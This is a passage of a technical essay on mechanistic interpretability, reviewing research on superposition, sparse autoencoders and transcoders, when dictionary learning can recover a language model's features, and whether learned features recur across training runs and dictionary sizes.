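Linsefors also doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Mathematical constructions show that a deep network of width *d* can imitate a circuit of width roughly *d*^1.5, using special layers to correct the errors along the way. For *d* = 10,000, the circuit's width would be about a million, ignoring slower-growing factors. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so using some to correct errors leaves fewer for other work. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't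 prove that training finds those weights or that they work better than a simpler use of the same neurons.

VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each part does one job, there are enough neurons for each job to have its own. However, the method may merge several rare jobs into one part or miss jobs that don't occur in its sample of text, and rare features are the ones most likely to be in superposition. A count below the number of neurons also wouldn't show that each neuron represents a single feature, because features can lie along directions that combine several neurons, or share a neuron by accident.

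### More facts than neurons

The most obvious objection is that language models know more facts than they have neurons, which Linsefors's post treats as a separate question. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the number of facts a model can store isn't capped at its number of neurons. Earlier experiments had found that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, at which *F* facts take a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*. Each neuron has many parameters. In Qwen3-8B, it has more than 12,000, with 4,096 in each of its gate, up-projection and output vectors.

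Garcia and colleagues give a formula for setting the weights of an MLP block so that it reaches this rate without training, and the block works inside a transformer. They describe the block as a Hebbian memory, which stores each association by adding a small change to weights that all the associations share, so no fact needs its own neuron. This is superposition if each fact counts as a feature, because the block then has more features than neurons. It may not be superposition if the features are the broader properties that facts have in common.

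To answer which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model might combine neurons for the first name, the last name and sports, none of which would have to be specific to Jordan. Even 100 neurons allow more than 75 million combinations of five. Shone and Dunlap found related concepts in the neurons behind a fact, which is consistent with this explanation. The phrase neurons in Pythia are harder to explain this way, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no obvious part in common. Where facts do work like the Jordan example, a dictionary with an entry for every fact would mostly list combinations of neurons that already make sense separately.

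## How a sparse dictionary can find such directions, and when it cannot

If features lie along directions that combine several neurons, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what the features are. They can search for them by training a sparse autoencoder, using only a large collection of activation vectors and the assumption that each vector is the sum of a few features from a large set. Statisticians and neuroscientists studied this problem, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning, long before anyone applied these methods to language models, and much of the theory of when the methods work comes from them.

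### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which gives every dictionary entry an activation, and a decoder, which multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

where *x* is the activation vector, *f* the list of entry activations and *x̂* the reconstruction. Each row of *E* holds the encoder weights of one entry, and each column of *D* is that entry's direction. The constants *b* and *c* are learned too. A negative value in *b* works as a threshold, because it keeps an entry silent on weak signals. Training minimizes the average of

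*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entry activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Counting the active entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

An overcomplete dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, so many different combinations of entries can produce the same vector. The sparsity penalty determines which combination is used.

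Training also keeps every direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could double the length of each direction and halve each activation, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty without making anything sparser. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it. They found that this caused some loss of performance on MLP activations.

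The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate a feature's activation, even when the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. If the true activation is *a* and the SAE outputs *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE outputs 0.9 for an activation of 1 and 0 for any activation below 0.1. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) notes that statisticians have known about this shrinkage since the 1990s.

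### Three features on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A and B each lie along one neuron's axis, and C lies between them. The first neuron responds to A and C and the second to B and C, so both are polysemantic.

When C alone is active at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with entries only for the two neuron axes can reconstruct it perfectly with two active entries, for an L1 penalty of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A dictionary that also has an entry for C needs only that entry, for a penalty of 1.0. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the lower penalty favors the dictionary that includes C, a direction that lies along neither neuron's axis.

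Favoring sparse descriptions also causes mistakes. If A is active at 0.6 and B at 0.8, the vector is again (0.6, 0.8), and the sparsest description is again C alone. If A stands for chess, B for cooking and C for Korean text, the SAE would label an English passage about a chess player's recipes as Korean. No method could tell the two cases apart from this vector alone, because A and B together produce the same activations as C.

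The same problem arises at other ratios. When A and B are both active at 1, the vector is (1, 1), and describing it as A plus B gives a penalty of 2. Describing it as C at 1.25 plus A at 0.25 gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.5. Whenever A and B are active together, at any strengths, some description that includes C has a lower penalty than the true one. Recovery in this example therefore depends on A and B rarely occurring together.

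The penalty can also create an entry for something that isn't a feature. If the network had only features A and B, but they often occurred together at about 0.6 and 0.8, an entry along C would still lower the loss. That entry would represent a common combination, like "French fantasy" in the library example.

### Other ways to learn a dictionary

Most newer SAEs control sparsity without an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU gives each entry a threshold, sets outputs below it to zero, and leaves outputs above it unchanged. All three methods avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

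TopK depends on a good choice of *k*, but nobody knows how many features are active in a real network. Suppose an SAE has entries for A, B and C and uses the same weights to encode and decode. When only C is active, the encoder outputs are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only C and reconstructs the input correctly. With *k* = 2, it also keeps B at 0.8 and reconstructs (0.6, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so training would push the entries away from these directions.

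Non-negative matrix factorization, an older method, starts with a table of activations that has one row per input and one column per neuron. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, one holding the directions and the other their strengths. Neither contains negative numbers, so the parts can't cancel each other. Because the method needs non-negative data, researchers can't apply it to gated neurons or the residual stream without first splitting the positive and negative values. It also wouldn't find C without an added sparsity penalty, because every pair of non-negative activations is already a weighted sum of A and B.

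A transcoder has nearly the same design as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so each dictionary entry has one direction that it detects in the input and another that it adds to the predicted output. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs, transcoders and their variants as versions of one optimization problem, so its theorems about what can go wrong apply to all of them.

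### When the theory guarantees recovery

A dictionary method has to find the right directions and then work out which of them are active in each vector. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems, because a method can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Knowing the right directions is enough to identify the active features only if different sets of features never produce the same vector. In the example, C alone produces the same vector as 0.6A + 0.8B, which means the three directions can cancel out: 0.6A + 0.8B − C = 0. If up to *k* features can be active at once, two competing descriptions involve at most 2*k* directions, so descriptions are unique only if no group of 2*k* or fewer directions can cancel out. Any three directions in a plane can cancel, so two neurons allow unique descriptions only when one feature is active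 at a time.

With noisy data, directions that almost cancel are also a problem. The usual safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every list of activations *z* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries. When δ is small, every small group of directions is close to being at right angles. Researchers also call such directions incoherent.

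Random directions have this property with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number active at once. For a million features with 100 active at once, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 920. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations that the constant is about two, so about 1,840 dimensions would be enough, well within the 4,096 of a typical model. But this assumes a search for the best sparse description of each vector. A linear readout, like a dot product with one fixed direction, would need about 20,000 dimensions. A feature can therefore lie along a direction and still be impossible to read reliably with a linear readout.

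Finding the directions also requires enough varied data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that under suitable conditions any sparse method that reconstructs the data must recover the original directions and activations, apart from trivial differences such as their order. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a similar result for an unknown number of features, which may be larger than the number of dimensions. That result requires at least as many data points as features and a limit on how many features each data point contains.

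*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adapts these conditions to SAEs. The reconstruction error must be small, and the directions within each combination that occurs must be nearly at right angles. The features must also appear in varied combinations and at varied strengths. Two SAEs that meet these conditions will have nearly the same dictionary and activations, and the difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. This agreement is necessary for both SAEs to be right, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

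The proof in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is about recovering the true features, but its conditions are much stricter. It applies only in the limit where features are almost never active, and only if no two directions have a positive dot product. A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most 2*d* such directions, so the proof covers at most two features per neuron. The three-feature example fails the dot-product condition, since A and C have a dot product of 0.6.

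Real activations violate several of these conditions:

- **Varied combinations.** Nelson and colleagues require that any feature can be the only one that two inputs have in common. A feature for golden retrievers never is if the network also has a feature for dogs, because two passages about retrievers share both.
- **Small reconstruction error.** On vectors of length one from the language model Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained had a squared error of 0.166.
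- **Features as single directions.** The ring of weekdays that some models form is an exception.

There may also be too little data to learn the rarest features. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would include about eight examples of a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. No one knows whether the true features are sparse and incoherent enough for a dictionary to find them, because checking would require knowing their directions.

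### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Dogs and dog breeds also illustrate two common faults in trained dictionaries. Suppose a network has a direction for dogs and another, at right angles to it, for border collies. A passage about a border collie activates both at strength 1. Separate entries for the two features would add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single entry halfway between them would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of 1.41, adding only 1.41 to the penalty. Training a TopK SAE also favors the combined entry, because it uses only one of the *k* places.

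In feature splitting, a large dictionary has separate entries for collies, huskies and other breeds, each containing part of the dog direction. No entry stands for dogs in general, even if the network uses such a feature. Each entry may still be easy to label, but the number of features a researcher finds depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary keeps an entry that fires on most dogs, but the collie entry has absorbed the dog direction, so the dog entry does not fire on collies. Someone who tested it on huskies and retrievers would conclude that it detects dogs. If the entry stood for deception instead, a safety monitor based on it would miss one kind of deception entirely. Tang and colleagues proved that if a dictionary can represent a set of parent concepts properly, it can also represent them with one subconcept absorbed, and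 that training can get stuck in such arrangements.

Training can get stuck on mixed entries even without a hierarchy. In another example from Tang and colleagues, a dictionary has two entries for two features at right angles. One entry fires on both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss from there, although one entry per feature would bring it to zero. Bricken and colleagues had already found that it helps to reset dead entries by pointing them at vectors the SAE reconstructs badly. When Tang and colleagues did this after 5,000 training steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than without the reset.

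A different problem is that an SAE with fewer entries than there are features can reduce its error by mixing features that tend to occur together, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench*. A larger dictionary is an obvious remedy, but it has limits too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, considered the region where all the ReLU entries in a group are active. If this region contains two points, it contains everything between them. So when the vectors for some huskies lie between the vectors for two collies, any group of entries that fires on both collies will also fire on those huskies, however large the dictionary is.

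### One pass instead of a search

Finding the best sparse description of a vector generally requires a separate search for each input. An SAE replaces the search with one pass through its encoder, which is much faster but less accurate, a loss known as the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best code for every vector.

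In the three-feature example, separate encoder weights solve part of the problem. For the A entry, weights of (1, −0.75) give 1 when A is active, 0 when C is active and a negative number when B is active, which ReLU turns into zero. But no weights work as well for C. Because C = 0.6A + 0.8B, any weighted sum that is positive for C must also be positive for A or B. A threshold can keep the C entry inactive when A or B is active alone at strengths up to 1, but the entry will then miss C whenever C's strength is below about 0.71. A search can still find C at these lower strengths, because given (0.3, 0.4) it identifies C at 0.5 as the sparsest description.

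O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE's encoder must have an amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The gap remains even where a search would find the unique right answer. In a small test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, sparse coding, which searches separately for each input, matched the true activations more than 10 percent better than the SAE.

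Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder for their SAE, about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself can't access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. They explain how complicated features could get into the activations, but are less convincing about how the next layer would extract them, which was the original worry.

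A better encoder improves reconstruction but doesn't reliably improve the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder's single pass with five steps that correct one another. On artificial data with random directions, the error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. On Pythia-160M it fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, and separate training runs produced less similar dictionaries than before.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs' errors came from the encoder or the dictionary. They trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested the SAEs on those combinations. A search that used the true directions was nearly perfect, even with 10,000 features. The same search with an SAE's learned directions was hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, so the learned directions were wrong. A classical dictionary-learning method found better directions with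 up to about 500 features, but it failed with 5,000, where its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

A stronger encoder can reconstruct vectors well even with a bad dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, which picks the entry that best fits a vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. The SAE that used it reconstructed best of the five kinds they compared, but it was poor at recovering the true features. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, which gives the search more ways to fit a vector with the wrong entries.

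### Tests with known features

Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. Two directions at right angles, together with their opposites, can reconstruct every vector in a plane exactly, even if none of these directions lies along A, B or C. Tang and colleagues found the same problem in a trained dictionary, which had almost no error although its directions matched none of the four true features.

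Researchers can measure how well a dictionary recovers the true directions only when they know those directions, so they make artificial activation vectors by adding up directions they chose. They compare the learned directions with the true ones, usually by cosine similarity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also measures whether each entry fires on the same inputs as its best-matching feature. The two measures can disagree, since an entry with the right direction may still have a bad threshold and fire on the wrong inputs.

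In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries, one per feature, and the correct level of sparsity. Tang and colleagues set an easier task, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, but counted a feature as recovered only if its cosine similarity with a dictionary entry was above 0.95.

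| Test | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, all features equally common | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost none | not tested |
| Korznikov and colleagues, some features much rarer | 43% | 7–9% | 7–9% | not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | 84.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues also tested a transcoder, which recovered 23.6 percent. They compared encoder weights, which can differ from a feature's direction for good reason, as the weights (1, −0.75) did. But the ReLU SAE's best matches had an average similarity of only 0.205, which is probably too low for this difference to be the main explanation.

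Korznikov and colleagues set a very hard task. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula *k* ln(*n*/*k*) gives about 101 dimensions needed, before any constant factor, and the test had 100. Even a perfect search might have failed to identify the active features in some vectors. The directions could still be found, since TopK found nearly all of them when the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active entries allows fewer alternative solutions.

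The test with rarer features gives the clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, yet TopK found about five times as many features as the others. The features they found were almost all among the most common. The most common 9 percent of features in this test account for about 59 percent of all feature activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly everything rare. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because the features of most interest may be rare.

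SynthSAEBench is closer to what researchers expect of real models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies, such as dogs and their breeds. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, so they can't recover every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect dictionaries for real models to be too small as well. They scored how well each entry's firing matched its feature, with 1 for a perfect match. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

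Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although their overall reconstruction was poor. In these SAEs, the first few entries must give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, so general features tend to come first. Choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error would have favored matching pursuit, which recovered the features much less well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on artificial data, where every feature is a direction, is unlikely to work on a real language model. This is reasonable if the artificial data is easier than real data, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly real features are correlated. A real model's features might also have helpful structure that random directions lack.

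Korznikov and colleagues ran a check on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. They started a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with random directions and kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It still explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for an SAE that could learn freely. However, the restricted SAEs could have learned something about the model, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature.

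## Whether learned features differ from neurons and recur across training runs

A dictionary whose entries stay close to random directions can reconstruct a model's activations almost as well as one that trains freely, so researchers need other ways to tell what a dictionary has learned about the model. Nobody knows the true features, so they can't check the dictionary against those. Instead, they compare its features with the network's neurons, since a dictionary that only returned the neurons would not be worth training. They also train a second dictionary from a different random starting point, called a seed, and look for the same features in it.

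### Measuring axis alignment

The simplest measure of axis alignment is a direction's highest cosine similarity to any neuron. For a direction of length one, this is the size of its largest weight, so (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) scores 0.8. The Hoyer index uses all the weights. For a layer of *p* neurons, it is

*H* = (√*p* − L1/L2) / (√*p* − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values and L2 is the direction's length. With four neurons, √*p* is 2, so for directions of length one the index is simply 2 − L1.

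| Direction | L1 | Hoyer index | Highest similarity to a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) | 1.84 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two directions with a weight of 0.8 are equally close to one neuron, but the index is much lower for the one that also involves three other neurons. The index also depends on layer size. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a direction that weights 100 of them equally scores 0.91, although its highest similarity to any neuron is 0.1.

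In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) studied what people can recognize in the images that activate a unit, and used the index to compare two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron they studied, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, then used non-negative matrix factorization to learn ten directions from its layer's activations on those images. The average index was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. They interpret the lower average as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition.

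Both figures are far from what a single neuron would score. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction that weighted 195 of them equally would score 0.40, and one that weighted 166 equally would score 0.45. A direction with random, normally distributed weights would score about 0.21. The difference between the networks is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence about superposition, because the index would also be lower if a network had merely rotated its features away from the neuron axes, or if a dictionary of ten entries blended features from the same images.

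### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Each learned feature of a transcoder has an encoder direction, which it detects in the MLP block's input, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the predicted output. A strongly active gated neuron has close equivalents of both. Its encoder direction is roughly the sum or difference of its up and gate vectors, depending on the neuron's sign, and its decoder direction is its output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a learned feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, a random direction's highest cosine similarity with any of a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would be below 0.1.

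The definition needs both the encoder and the decoder condition. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled features whose decoders closely matched a neuron and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired. The predictions were almost perfect when the encoders also matched closely, but only slightly better than chance when encoder similarity was below 0.5.

In most of the 13 open transcoders they examined, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features formed a distinct cluster. They were usually a small part of the dictionary but a large part of its activity, especially in later layers. Some examples, with a cutoff of 0.7:

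| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser transcoder) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |

In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 7 percent of the dictionary but account for 53 percent of the activations, because they fire roughly 15 times as often as other features. They account for more than half of the activations in the later half of the layers in seven of the 13 transcoders. In a single layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, their share reaches 83 percent with a cutoff of 0.6. Their share in the earlier half ranges from 10 to 46 percent, and it is close to zero in the first layers of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski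 suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

Transcoders, unsurprisingly, copy neurons. An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so copying a neuron that is often strongly active is an easy way to predict that output. The training loss doesn't reward the transcoder for choosing monosemantic neurons. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B fires on both "red" and "transparent", and the feature that copies it in a transcoder from Google's Gemma Scope collection has the same two meanings. The overlap therefore shows how much of a transcoder duplicates the MLP, but not that the duplicated neurons are monosemantic.

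### What the other features match

If the remaining features describe real parts of the MLP's computation, they should help predict how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The MLP's Jacobian is a table of these changes. Each active feature in a transcoder adds the product of its decoder and encoder directions to the transcoder's own Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the two Jacobians into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity. For a Gemma Scope transcoder of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 with all the features, about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

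The test could undervalue features that combine neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of tables, one per neuron. In a simplified case where all the directions are at right angles, a copy of a neuron overlaps with the Jacobian in proportion to how steeply that neuron responds to the input. A feature that merges several neurons in equal parts overlaps in proportion to the average steepness of their responses. Merging a few neurons that respond steeply should therefore score about as well as copying one, but merging a hundred that mostly respond weakly would score badly even if the feature were accurate. So the low score makes it unlikely that most of the other features are combinations of a few steeply responding neurons, but it is weaker evidence against combinations of many. The Jacobian also covers only very small changes to the input.

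Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether features recur across training runs by training pairs of TopK transcoders, identical except for their seeds, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Dictionary entries | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
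|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

Features that match a neuron almost always recur across training runs, while other features rarely do. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that even the largest dictionary has only 22,000 recurring features, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. This similarity is misleading, because more than half of those 22,000 features do not match a neuron. Recurring features without a neuron match increase from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest, while the number of recurring neuron features levels off. In these transcoders, neuron features account for only 13 to 25 percent of activations, far less than in the Gemma Scope transcoders for the same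 model.

The pattern is different in JumpReLU transcoders, which give each entry its own threshold. Those with about 262,000 entries had 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this group, which is a serious exception to their general conclusion that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

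Their last check compares trained features with their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, the typical neuron feature's encoder direction ended up almost at right angles to its starting direction. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, and many stayed above 0.8, whereas two unrelated directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed something similar in sparse autoencoders, where the loss stopped falling early, while the decoder directions were still near their starting points. They suggest that training is "lazy", meaning that small adjustments to random directions remove most of the error.

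If two dictionaries keep traces of their random starting points, those traces will differ, which partly explains why so few features recur. JumpReLU transcoders are again an exception, because most of their live features move far from where they started, whether or not they match a neuron. Shared starting points can also make features look more consistent than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (2025) that it used the same seed for every sparse autoencoder in its original Gemma Scope collection, so similar features in different layers may partly reflect a common starting point.

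The encoder's starting directions can also affect how many learned features resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started these directions near neurons instead of at random, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Training reached the same loss sooner, so the loss doesn't strongly favor directions away from the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

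In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not reliably learn the same features across training runs. They trained two SAEs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7.

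By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained for Pythia with different random seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight, so training a few more SAEs would not produce a complete list of features.

Many of the unmatched features still had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, but its alignment with its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

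Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across runs and that longer training increased agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the transcoders in the table above on only about 490 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used, so some of the unmatched features might have become more consistent with more training. But short training can't be the whole explanation, since their JumpReLU transcoders had even less training and still had many more recurring features.

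In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more precisely by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

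SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more consistent. At a similar sparsity, 81 percent of their features were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable, but they explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK. Getting the most repeatable features may therefore mean accepting worse reconstruction, but smaller gains in consistency need not make reconstruction worse. One JumpReLU SAE explained 90 percent of the variance, as much as the best TopK SAE, though with somewhat more entries active at once. About 60 percent of its features were stable and 4 percent unstable, compared with 50 and 12 percent for the TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the most stable features from several runs into a dictionary and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

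Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about single training runs. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. This is an average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so it doesn't mean that 80 percent of features recur. If every feature had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a cutoff of 0.7. If 60 percent matched perfectly and the rest at 0.5, the average would be the same, but only 60 percent would pass.

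Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which SAEs must agree if the data include a suitable set of *k* × C(*n*, *k*)² vectors. Here *n* is the number of features, *k* is the number active at once, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 vectors. In a test of this size with known features, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true directions using only 50,000 vectors, so a small problem needs less data than the theorem requires. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the required number has more than 360 digits, so the theorem can't explain why real SAEs agree as much as they do.

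### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run with a given dictionary size produced the same features, the researcher would still have to choose the size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach one correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic (cannot be broken into smaller ones).

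To test completeness, they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries for the residual stream of GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 entries had no counterpart in the smaller one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. For example, the larger SAE had an entry for the phrase "make sure", but the closest entries in the smaller one had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding an unmatched entry to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding an entry that did have a counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

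Larger dictionaries have a different problem. The sparsity penalty favors using one entry for a combination over using two for its parts, and a larger dictionary has room for more combinations. For example, it might have an entry for blue squares where a smaller one would use its entries for blue and for squares, although the extra entry adds no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Its entries resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

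The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the large SAE's directions. Some of the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein, so these results don't show that the Einstein entry is only a combination of broader ones. But they make it hard to defend any one SAE size as correct. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Artifacts or alternative decompositions

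Learned features that neither match a neuron nor recur across training runs may be artifacts, directions that reduce the reconstruction error but correspond to nothing the model uses. Or they may describe something real that a dictionary can divide up in many equally good ways.

To illustrate the second possibility, suppose a model represents the time of day as evenly spaced points on a circle, and an SAE has three entries for it, 120 degrees apart. Another SAE could have the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees and reconstruct the points equally well. The closest directions in the two SAEs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a comparison would find no shared features, even though both SAEs had found the same plane.

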